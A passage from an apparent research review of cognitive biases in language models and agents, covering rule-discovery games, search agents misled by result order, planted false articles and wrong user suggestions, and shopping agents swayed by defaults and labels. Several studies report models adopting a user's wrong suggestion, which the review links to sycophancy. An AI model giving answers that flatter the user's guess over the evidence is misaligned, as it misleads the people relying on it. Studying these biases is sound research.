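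In an easier version of the game, models received a list of possible rules and were told that each was equally likely. Here, by contrast, Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model's success rate stayed at 79 percent. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that a better strategy made less difference because the game was easier.

### Training the habit into a model

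Instructions have to be repeated in every conversation, so the team also tried to train the behaviour into the models. They recorded the tests that a model proposed under Think-in-Opposites, including its reasoning, and trained a model to produce the same tests under the basic instructions. Training Qwen3-32B on its own recordings raised its success rate on new rules from 41 to 64 percent. The same method raised the smaller Qwen3-8B from 21 to 35 percent, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. Qwen3-8B reached 59 percent when trained on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites recordings. It also reached 44 percent when trained on the larger model's tests under the basic instructions, so part of the gain came from learning from a stronger model.

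To see whether the habit would carry over to other tasks, the team first tried the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. Some objects, called blickets, can switch on a machine. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one blicket, exactly one or all of them. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57 to 77 percent, though giving the untrained model Think-in-Opposites instructions raised it to 86 percent. With the same training, Qwen3-8B went from 32 to 34 percent, which could easily be chance.

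The other task was mathematics. Each model attempted competition problems and, whenever it was wrong, was told so and tried again, up to five times. This time the training helped the smaller model. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 33 to 60 percent on AIME 2025, a competition for school students, and from 30 to 40 percent on a harder set called BeyondAIME. Qwen3-32B's gains, from 73 to 80 percent and from 52 to 54 percent, weren't significant.

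Jhaveri and colleagues see the mathematics results as evidence that a model trained to question its guesses also gets better at correcting itself. That is possible, but repeating a mistaken calculation is only loosely similar to choosing one-sided evidence. The final scores also include problems solved at the first attempt, so they don't measure self-correction alone, and the training could have improved the model's reasoning more generally. A fair control would be the same model trained on recordings of games it played without Think-in-Opposites.

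### When testing positive cases makes sense

All these studies treat a low ratio as a sign of bias, but Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that this is often a mistake. They call a test positive if the player expects the example to fit the hidden rule, and negative if the player expects it not to. People mostly use positive tests, but these can still disprove a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the hidden rule.

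If the guess is "goes up by 2" and the hidden rule is the broader "increasing order", every positive test gets a "yes", and only a negative test such as 2, 4, 7 can expose the error. If the hidden rule is the narrower "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 gets a "no", which disproves the guess. Negative tests can't disprove the guess in this case, because any triple that doesn't go up by 2 also breaks the hidden rule. If the hidden rule is "three even numbers", which overlaps with the guess, either kind of test can work, because 1, 3, 5 gets an unexpected "no" and 4, 6, 2 gets an unexpected "yes".

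Players don't know which situation they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better bet. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 kinds of mushroom in a region are poisonous, and that someone's rule for spotting them also picks out 100 kinds, of which 60 really are poisonous. Checking a mushroom that the rule calls poisonous has a 40 percent chance of revealing a mistake (40 out of 100). Checking one that the rule calls safe has a chance of only 4.4 percent (40 out of 900). In general, if the guess covers the same share of cases, p, as the truth, then:

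chance that a positive test disproves the guess / chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p

When p is 10 percent, positive tests are nine times as likely as negative tests to find an error. They lose this advantage when p reaches 50 percent, but people usually investigate things that are fairly rare, such as diseases or faults. Wason's task is an exception because he deliberately chose a starting triple that suggests too narrow a rule.

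This account also helps explain Dual-Goal. In an earlier DAX and MED experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, people did much better than usual even though they made fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for positive examples of each. Every example of MED is also a triple that doesn't fit the DAX rule, so they found the evidence they needed without trying to disprove anything.

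Jhaveri and colleagues accept that a compatible test can disprove a guess when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, but say they follow Wason's design because their hidden rules are generally broad. This is only partly convincing, since the rules in their test games include "all cube numbers", "all prime numbers" and "all end with 1". If a model sees 97, 67, 37 and guesses "decreasing order" when the rule is "all prime", the compatible test 9, 8, 6 disproves the guess. Whether a compatible test can do this depends on how the guess relates to the hidden rule, and the study didn't record that relationship.

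### A word game with newer models

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, built their game around this objection. The player sees three words, such as the names of a bat, another mammal and a bird, and must find the category they share. The words come from a subcategory, such as vertebrates, but the answer is a broader category, such as animals, so first guesses tend to be too narrow. Negative tests are necessary in this situation. The player has 20 turns and can use each to test three new words or name the category.

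Twelve models, including some from early 2026, played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75 percent of its games, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive. For the models that didn't use reasoning, between 66 and 82 percent of tests were positive, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41 percent of its games. Reasoning alone wasn't enough to do well, since the small reasoning models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B solved only 12 and 21 percent.

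The stronger reasoning models thus mostly made negative tests, whereas every model in Jhaveri and colleagues' study mostly made compatible ones. Newer models may have improved, but the studies also used different games and measures. Bertolazzi and colleagues had each model classify its own tests by what it was trying to do, so a mistake shouldn't count as an attempt to disprove a guess. However, a weak model may classify its tests badly.

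They also had GPT-5-Mini compare every guess with the answer. For almost all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests, as the team had intended. Models that made more positive tests disproved their guesses less often, with a correlation of −0.94 across the 12 models. A preference for positive tests was therefore a poor strategy in this game. The result doesn't extend to games where the first guess is usually too broad. A model that adapts well should make more positive tests in those games, but neither study tried them.

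The link with success is also only a correlation. GPT-5.2-Chat made positive tests 20 percent of the time in games it won and 50 percent in games it lost, but harder categories could have caused both the positive tests and the losses. Its guesses also differed when it lost. In 92 percent of the games it lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about the words themselves, such as their spelling, instead of what they meant. More negative tests might not have helped if it was looking for the wrong kind of rule.

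## Experiments on AI agents that search for information

A search agent has a harder job than a player in a rule-discovery game, where every test gets a true answer. The agent also has to choose which sources to read and decide which to believe, and it can make mistakes at several points.

### The stages of a search

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a medicine causes headaches, and adds that they think it does. The agent first writes a search query, and "medicine causes headaches" will bring up different pages from "medicine side effects trial". It then chooses which results to open, usually based on a title and a line or two of text. After reading those pages, it decides how much weight to give each one and writes an answer.

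A one-sided query can keep evidence against the agent's current hypothesis out of the results. The agent can also see such evidence in the results and not open it, or open it and give it too little weight. Researchers can record exactly what the agent searches for, what results it gets and which ones it opens, but they have to infer from its answers how much weight it gives the evidence.

### A thousand invented worlds

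In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) recorded all these stages for ten models. Five were Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5), two were from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol), and three were from different Chinese companies (Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5).

A program generated 1,000 small worlds of invented people and events, each with 19 to 29 documents. No model could have memorised the answers, and the researchers knew which answer each document supported. The agents had two tools. One searched by keyword and returned up to three titles with nine-word snippets, and the other opened one document at a time. Three main experiments, on anchoring, sunk cost and confirmation bias, used 200 worlds each. The other 400 worlds differed in how many documents supported the wrong answer.

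This gives the researchers unusual control, but the typical document is only 17 or 18 words long. Web pages are much longer, and modern search engines do more than match keywords, so the effects may be larger or smaller in real searches.

### The order of the results

In one world, the question is "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" Three documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, two support Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The agent's first search returns the symposium's bulletin, which names Morrow, some recollections of the symposium, which name Ashdown, and a page about someone else. The bulletin comes first in one version of the test, and the recollections come first in the other. A bulletin may look more reliable than recollections, but that is true in both versions, so it can't explain a difference in results between them.

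The agent can make only three tool calls. In one run with the bulletin first, Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened both documents and reported that they disagreed. The graders recorded this as no choice.

Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5, and was 26 points for Opus 5. Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a reliable result.

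GLM-5's small increase is a little misleading, because with the wrong document first, it declined to choose in 91 percent of runs, and nearly all its choices in the rest were wrong. Declining was arguably the best response. An agent that opens both documents has one source for each name, and with only three calls it has little chance of finding the other documents that would break the tie. An agent that chooses anyway has no good reason to prefer the first result in this test, though it might on the real web, where search engines try to rank better pages higher.

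Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents at once, without having them search. They then detected no order effect in nine of the ten models, and one of 7.5 points in Qwen3-Next. They suggest that answers are more sensitive to order when an agent has to search. That may be true, but a model given all five documents also has the full evidence, which favours Ashdown by three to two, so searching isn't the only difference between the two tasks. GLM-5 still declined to choose in most of these runs, so a low rate of wrong answers doesn't mean that a model usually answers correctly.

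Judging by the documents they opened, Opus 5 seems to have gone wrong mainly by not opening the right evidence, and MiniMax M2.5 by giving it too little weight. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one, but it gave the wrong name in 43 percent of the 142 runs where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right evidence in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in 66 percent of them. The models chose which documents to open, however, so the runs may have differed in other ways too.

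The size of the effect also depends on the test's design. For Opus 5, the effect was 7 points in the first version, which inserted a document at the top of the page and loosely enforced the limit on tool calls. It was 36 points when the limit was strict, and 26 in the final version.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found even larger drops in a more realistic setting, with 15,476 invented articles on 77 websites. They placed one detailed, false article at the top of the agent's first results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and the accuracy of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 48.4 to 16.7 percent. GPT-5 hardly searched any further, averaging 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it. In a small sample, people using the same search tool scored 93 percent with the false article and 98 percent without it.

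This design adds a document instead of reordering the existing ones, so the drop combines the effects of a convincing falsehood and its position. Placing the same document lower on the page would separate the two. Models also don't favour the top of every list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when options appeared in random order, most models showed little preference for early positions, while people showed a stronger one.

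### Continuing down a dead end

Xiao and Yu tested whether agents persist with a failing search, as people persist with failing projects in the sunk cost effect. They gave the agents a history of up to ten unsuccessful steps before the agents started.

One question is "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" A chain of four documents shows that the curator was Dagny Hollman, who left an observatory in 1951 to set up Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain runs from the organising committee to a different organisation and never reaches the answer. In the dead-end version, the agent's history already contains ten searches along the second chain, with the results the tool would have returned. A control history has the same number of steps and almost the same length, but covers unrelated documents. The agent then gets 12 tool calls of its own, and the researchers check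 whether any of its searches returns mostly documents from the first chain.

With no history, all nine models found the productive chain every time. With the control history, eight still did, and Qwen3-Next found it in 87 percent of runs. With the dead-end history, Qwen3-Next's rate was 23.5 percent, 63.5 points lower than with the control history. The rates of seven other models fell by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax M2.5's did not change. The length of the history therefore can't explain most of the decline. The comparison excludes Fable 5 because its safety filter blocked the invented histories.

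It is less clear that this is a sunk cost effect. Psychologists have linked the effect in people to personal responsibility for the earlier decision, but in these experiments, describing the work as the agent's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. The dead-end history also contains apparent leads, in the form of people and organisations connected with the Norwick Trials, while the control history contains none. And the prompt asked the agent to continue from where it had left off, which a model could take as an instruction to stay on the same path.

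In a looser version of the experiment, the agents did the early work themselves, but the tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Many runs ended before the agent made an unsteered search. In the runs that included one, nine of the ten models changed course more than three-quarters of the time.

### A wrong suggestion from the user

A typical question in the third experiment is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. First-hand records from the time support the right author, Dagny Vantiel, while later records credit Maren Corvane. In one version, the user only asks the question. In another, the user adds that they believe the answer is Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent can make eight tool calls, enough to read documents on both sides.

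The wrong suggestion had no detected effect on the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The table shows its effect on the six other models with usable results, as a fall in percentage points compared with no suggestion.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs that found counter-evidence | Runs that opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
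| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A simple product separates finding from opening:

share of runs that open counter-evidence = share that find it × share of those that open it

For Luna, the suggestion changed this product from 0.76 × 0.99 to 0.21 × 1.00. Luna rarely found counter-evidence after the suggestion, but it always opened what it found. For Qwen3-Next, the product went from 0.76 × 0.77 to 0.66 × 0.39, so most of the drop came from not opening counter-evidence it had found.

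Luna's queries explain much of its failure. The share containing the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and a keyword search for "Corvane" mostly returns documents about Corvane. Searching for the name is a natural way to check it, and resembles the compatible tests that Jhaveri and colleagues counted in their number game. The keyword tool may have exaggerated this problem, because a search engine that looked for pages about the book, whatever names they contained, might have returned evidence for both sides.

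MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually found and opened the counter-evidence but often still answered wrongly. After opening it, GLM-5 gave a particular wrong name in 25 percent of runs when the user had suggested that name, and in 1 percent when the user had suggested nothing. For MiniMax M2.5, the rates were 45 and 23 percent, so about half of the errors it made after a suggestion may have had another cause.

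Xiao and Yu treat this experiment as a test of confirmation bias, but accept that it could equally show sycophancy or trust in the user. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so the models tended to follow the user whether the suggestion was right or wrong. In another version, the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy much less, and the only clear effect was an improvement for GLM-5. But a model has no information about an invented book, so its hypothesis can only be a guess and will usually differ from the user's. A fair comparison would use the same wrong name in both versions.

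### Telling agents to look at the other side

An obvious remedy is to ask the agent for counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu kept the wrong suggestion in place and tried two instructions on six of the models: to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis, and to open at least one source for each candidate.

The instruction to search for opposing evidence worked well for the models that had failed to find it. Luna's accuracy rose by 30 points and Sol's by 40, and both opened counter-evidence much more often. Qwen3-Next's accuracy also rose, by 23 points. The instruction to open a source for each candidate raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the model opened barely any more counter-evidence than before.

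For models that had already been reading both sides, changes in accuracy did not match changes in how much counter-evidence they opened. When told to search for opposing evidence, GLM-5 opened almost no extra counter-evidence, but its accuracy rose by 30 points. The instruction may have changed how it weighed what it had read. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence in 7 percent more of its runs, yet its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. One possible reason is that a model told to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis will do so even when that hypothesis is right. These tests were exploratory, but they show that counting the documents a model opens is a poor substitute for checking its answers.

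### Long searches on harder questions

Research agents often run dozens of searches on one question, which gives an early mistake more time to do damage. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes this danger as premature commitment, where an agent settles early on one interpretation, which prevents useful revision. Such a run can look coherent, and repeating it may not expose the mistake, because a confidently wrong agent can give the same answer each time.

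Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, measured one form of this, repeated searching for the same wrong answer, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One question describes a person who became a coordinator in 2012, released a debut single between 2010 and 2015, and has a child born in the United States. The answer is a Kenyan actor, but the agent in the paper's example kept searching for Filipino actresses. A language model with access to the right answer checked each run's queries for this behavior. In four search systems built on o3, between 6.7 and 9.7 percent of runs spent at least half their searches on the same wrong answer.

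Yen and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their measure is broader than the usual definition. It would also count searches meant to rule out a wrong candidate, and cases where an agent stays with one because it has no better lead. Other problems were more common. In every system, at least a third of runs consisted mostly of searches too vague to narrow the question down.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents built on open-weight models on 830 questions, using human judgements of which documents contained the answer. For five of the six, most errors occurred because the agent never found a document with the answer. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. The extra length doesn't necessarily show stubbornness, since an agent without an answer has a good reason to keep looking.

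One of their cases looks like anchoring on a misread clue. The task was to name the official bird of a state identified by several clues, one of which was that it borders a region of a neighbouring country. The correct answer is Idaho's mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 interpreted the clue as allowing a state outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the remaining clues fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate state after another and answered correctly.

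Yet GLM 5.1, which tended to pick a candidate early and then verify it, was the most accurate of the six agents, with 74 percent of its answers correct. It succeeded on 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong and failed on 68 that Kimi K2.6 got right. Committing early is therefore often a good strategy, but it becomes a bias when the agent stops responding to evidence that the candidate is wrong.

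Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts mark the harmful errors in 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These included unsupported claims that the agent later treated as fact. Anchoring was rarer than gaps in the evidence, but runs with anchoring were more likely to fail. This is only a correlation, since hard questions could cause both anchoring and failure. About 37 percent of successful runs also contained errors, which grading only the final answer would have missed.

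*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a bad start more directly. It ranked five competing hypotheses by plausibility and started a GPT-4o research agent from either the most or the least plausible. Later evidence overturned 24 percent of the conclusions the agent accepted when it started from the most plausible hypothesis, and 46 percent when it started from the least plausible. Part of this increase is unsurprising because an implausible hypothesis is more likely to be false, but a careful agent would have waited for better evidence before accepting it.

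Abaskohi and colleagues then added a control program that blocks conclusions when they would be hard to undo and withdraws accepted conclusions when strong counter-evidence arrives. With the worst starting hypothesis, it reduced the share of overturned conclusions from 46 to 20 percent. Across their tests, the program made runs about 14 percent slower.

### Grading documents one after another

Language models also grade how relevant documents are to a query, and developers use such grades to train and compare search engines. Human graders tend to give a document a higher grade if the ones before it were poor. This is called threshold priming, in which earlier documents set a threshold for judging later ones.

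*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the documents a model has just graded affect the grade it gives the next ones. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. The models graded documents that human assessors had given a 2 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The same documents followed four excellent ones (grade 3) in one batch and four irrelevant ones (grade 0) in another. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave them an average grade of 0.88 after the excellent documents and 1.74 after the irrelevant ones. A grade should depend only on the query and the document, so this difference is an error of consistency.

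With four documents in each part of the batch, each model showed the effect on at least eight of the ten queries. The grades moved away from those of the earlier documents, whereas anchoring would have pulled them closer. But with eight documents in each part, Llama 2 70B's grades shifted slightly in the other direction, so the effect isn't stable even within one model.

In a follow-up with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by giving the models personalities through prompts. An emotionally stable personality reduced it in six of eight test set-ups for each model. A highly agreeable one reduced it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Any reduction counted, however small, so a prompt with no real effect could pass about half the time by chance. The team also didn't check whether the grades became more accurate,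 and a model that gave every document the same grade would have scored perfectly on their measure.

Grading each document in a separate conversation would remove the influence of earlier documents, but it would cost more. A search agent can't easily do the same because it has to compare its sources before it answers.

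## Experiments on AI agents that choose among options

After gathering information, an AI agent often has to choose something for its user, such as a product, a hotel or a supplier. Researchers test how nudges affect these choices. A nudge is a feature of how options are presented, such as a default, that steers choice without removing any option. Frey and Ethayarajh explain in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) that putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge, but banning or taxing unhealthy food is not.

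Nudges make a good test because the options stay the same and only their presentation changes. If an agent picks a product more often when a website has preselected it, the product itself can't explain the difference. But a nudge, like an anchor, may carry useful information.

### A game of hidden prizes

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, used a game about baskets of prizes to study nudges in people. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, turned the game into text and gave it to eight models, using the earlier results as the human baseline. They extended the work to 14 models in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026). The newest were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which later models have replaced.

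The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table shows how many points each type is worth, but hides how many prizes of that type each basket holds. The numbers run from 0 to 10 and average 5. The player can reveal them one cell at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket:

score = sum of (number of prizes × points per prize) − cost of reveals

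The points per prize always add up to 30, so a basket picked at random is worth 150 on average.

Here is an invented round with two types of prize. The player can't see the numbers of prizes at the start.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prizes | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B prizes | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Value if A and B are worth 15 each | 135 | 150 | 180 | 120 | 150 |
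| Value if A is worth 27 and B is worth 3 | 147 | 198 | 132 | 96 | 174 |

In the default condition, the game offers the basket with the most prizes, basket 3 here, with a note that this basket is worth the most when the prizes are equally valuable. If A and B are worth 15 each, a good player accepts immediately and earns 180, because no reveal could lead to a better basket.

If A is worth 27, a good player declines but still uses the hint. Basket 3 has the most prizes overall, so it may well have many A prizes, and its A cell is a sensible one to reveal first. It shows 4. The player then finds 5 in basket 1 and 7 in basket 2. Numbers above 7 are unusual. If another basket had, say, a 5 percent chance of holding eight A prizes and almost no chance of holding more, another reveal would add 0.05 × 27 = 1.35 points on average but deduct 2. The player therefore stops and takes basket 2, scoring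 198 − 6 = 192, which is 60 more than the default.

### How people and models responded

People chose the default basket 88 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for that same basket when there was no default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose the default every time. The rates for GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't differ significantly from people's.

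However, accepting every default was a good policy in this game. In the 2025 results, the four models that always did so averaged about 180 points, compared with 175 for people and about 184 for optimal play. Cherep and colleagues argue that such scores can hide indiscriminate compliance, and they are right that a good score doesn't show good judgement. People accepted the default less often than most models, but they weren't very discriminating either, accepting it about equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

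The suggestion condition gives better evidence of a fault. The game points out a random basket and reveals its largest number for free, with a message such as "Consider basket 5 - it has 6 B prizes!" When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 35 percent of the time. All eight models in the 2025 study took it more often, from 62 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. This lowered some models' scores. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 171 points without a suggestion and less than 160 with an early one. The four strongest models in the 2026 study again took early suggestions about as often as people did.

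When the suggestion came after a provisional choice, many models still accepted it more often than people did, but o3 Mini accepted it only 7 percent of the time. The human rate was 34 percent in the 2025 analysis and 25 percent in the 2026 analysis, although both used the same human data. Small gaps between people and models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

In the highlighting condition, revealing one type of prize costs 1 point instead of 3. In the study, starting with that prize counts as suboptimal if another type is worth more. People did so 57 percent of the time, GPT-4o 83 percent and GPT-5 Mini 95 percent. This is a weaker test because the discount changes the player's incentives, so it isn't strictly a nudge. Starting with the discounted prize can also be sensible, for example when it is worth 13 points and costs 1 to reveal, while the best prize is worth 16 and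 costs 3.

Many models did respond to the value of information. In another condition, the game revealed six cells at the start, and the team varied how useful these cells were. As the cells became more useful, people's average score rose from 163 to 175 and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini's score stayed between 130 and 138, below the 150 that a random pick would earn, partly because it spent so much on reveals.

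More reasoning also reduced the effect of nudges. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default basket 99 percent of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did, but the rounds cost about 100 times as much.

### Choosing between two products in a web shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used a realistic online shop instead of baskets. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the "best" product in the cart. A program changed the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" below a title. The team ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each.

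The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people or a model would choose a product. In the last column, the two products had the same rating and price.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
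| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Many models were more susceptible than people on every dimension measured. Cherep and colleagues write that this was true of the agents in general, but o3 and GPT-5 Mini responded to nudges slightly less than people did in the ordinary shop. The largest effects come from the version with equal ratings and prices, which wasn't tested on people. A best-seller label is a reasonable tie-breaker when there is so little else to go on.

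Some of the messages were also more than nudges. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, and "This product cannot be returned" is a good reason to hesitate. The most effective message described a product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, which is relevant evidence if true.

The response to ratings looks harder to defend. A higher rating raised o3's chance of choosing a product by 78 percentage points, although the ratings in a pair differed by at most 10 percentage points. One product's rating was based on only two reviews, which is very weak evidence of quality. The order effects are the clearest fault. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it viewed first, regardless of ratings and prices.

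The team also gave six models a description of the user. If the user didn't trust expert recommendations, expert endorsements had almost no effect on the models' choices. If the user valued expert recommendations highly, the models followed the endorsements nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating. So the models could discount a nudge, but they tended to treat a mild preference as a strict rule.

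Sellers may already be adapting to AI shopping agents. Frey and Ethayarajh analysed over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how well a model could predict from a listing's text whether a shopping model would select it. Prediction improved sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while a study with people found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them. The trend doesn't show that sellers adapted their listings on purpose, or that agents now buy more from them.

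### More reasoning, weaker defaults and stronger labels

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that used a simulated grocery shop through its graphical interface, by opening tabs and clicking on products. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. In each of 3,600 runs, the agent shopped for a meal with friends and bought one of two products in each of six categories.

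The shop presented the products neutrally, preselected one of each pair, or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the target of the nudge in half of the runs, so a nudge with no effect would leave the target's share of choices at 50 percent.

| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
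| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning therefore weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the label, but the effects varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the default's share from 84 to 48 percent, which removed its effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the label's share from 91 to 99 percent.

Halimeh and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic and slow, deliberate kinds. On this account, defaults act on automatic thinking and social information acts on deliberate thinking, so an agent that reasons more becomes less open to defaults and more open to social information. A simpler explanation is that the label gives some evidence of quality, while preselection gives very little. An agent that thinks harder about which product is better should then give more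 weight to the label and less to the default. Calling both responses "susceptibility" obscures this difference. The rise from 96 to 98 percent is also small, though there was little room for a larger one.

### Models that choose without generating text

In *Nudging Decision Models* (November 2026), Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues ran a similar experiment on decision models, a new type of model that gives each available option a probability instead of writing an answer. At every step, the model received the page's text, its past actions and a list of things it could click, and the agent clicked the item the model gave the highest probability. They tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI.

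Without a nudge, all three chose the target product 47 to 49 percent of the time. When it was preselected, they chose it at least 97.5 percent of the time. The satisfaction label had a smaller and more varied effect. Decision-1 chose the labelled product 75 percent of the time, Jev 82 percent and d1 96 percent.

Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as the pattern that dual-process theory predicts for fast, automatic thinking, and contrast it with the behavior of language models that reason. But the language models in the earlier study responded more to the label than to the default even when their reasoning was off, so the lack of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

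The way the shop works may partly explain why agents keep the default. In the neutral version, the agent has to click on a product before it can move on. When the shop has already selected one, the agent's most probable next click may be the next tab, so it could keep the default without comparing the products. The two studies also used slightly different instructions and software, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

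### Shortcut, trust or salient text

These results have at least three possible explanations. An agent may take a human-like shortcut by accepting a default instead of comparing options. It may treat a recommendation as evidence that a basket or product is good. Or it may respond to any text that stands out, whatever the text means.

Trust explains much of what the stronger models did. The default in the basket game was a good choice on average, and the satisfaction label would be a good reason to buy if it were true. The user descriptions also affected whether the models followed the endorsements, which were equally visible either way, and this counts against a simple response to salient text. Even the random suggestions could have misled a trusting player, because the instructions didn't say that they were random. Sensitivity to superficial features better explains the behaviour of GPT-4.1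 Nano, which chose by position. The evidence for a human-like shortcut is weaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped following defaults when it reasoned more, which would fit if it had been using them to avoid comparing the options, but it may instead have realised that the preselection carried no information.

A random default would help to separate the three explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of results. The game would preselect a basket as usual but truthfully state that a random draw had picked it. Researchers would run this version once with hidden cells that cost 2 points each to reveal and once with every cell visible for free, and compare both with rounds that had no default.

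| Explanation | Random default, cells hidden | Random default, all cells visible |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that saves effort | Raises the basket's share | No effect |
| Trust in the task's information | No effect | No effect |
| Sensitivity to salient text | Raises the basket's share | Raises the basket's share |

The instructions would also have to say that the player is free to choose any basket. Otherwise, a model might read the preselection as a request, and its compliance would look like sensitivity to salient text. People should play the same rounds to show whether their choices also change when the cells become visible. The same control could test whether the status quo bias in chatbots' climate advice depends on trust in whoever made the existing policy.

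## Experiments that alter training or look inside the model

Most of the experiments so far changed the input to a model that was already trained. They can reveal a bias but provide little evidence of how the model acquired it. To find the cause, researchers can change a model's training and see whether the bias changes too, or examine the model's internal calculations while it answers. Both methods usually require access to the model's weights, so most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small and old.

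### Four possible sources in training

A model may show a bias because it copies patterns in human text. If people who have just mentioned a high number tend to write high estimates, a model that predicts their words well will do the same. If this is the cause, the bias should exist after pretraining, go in the same direction as in people, and show up in unfamiliar problems. It should also differ between models pretrained on different text.

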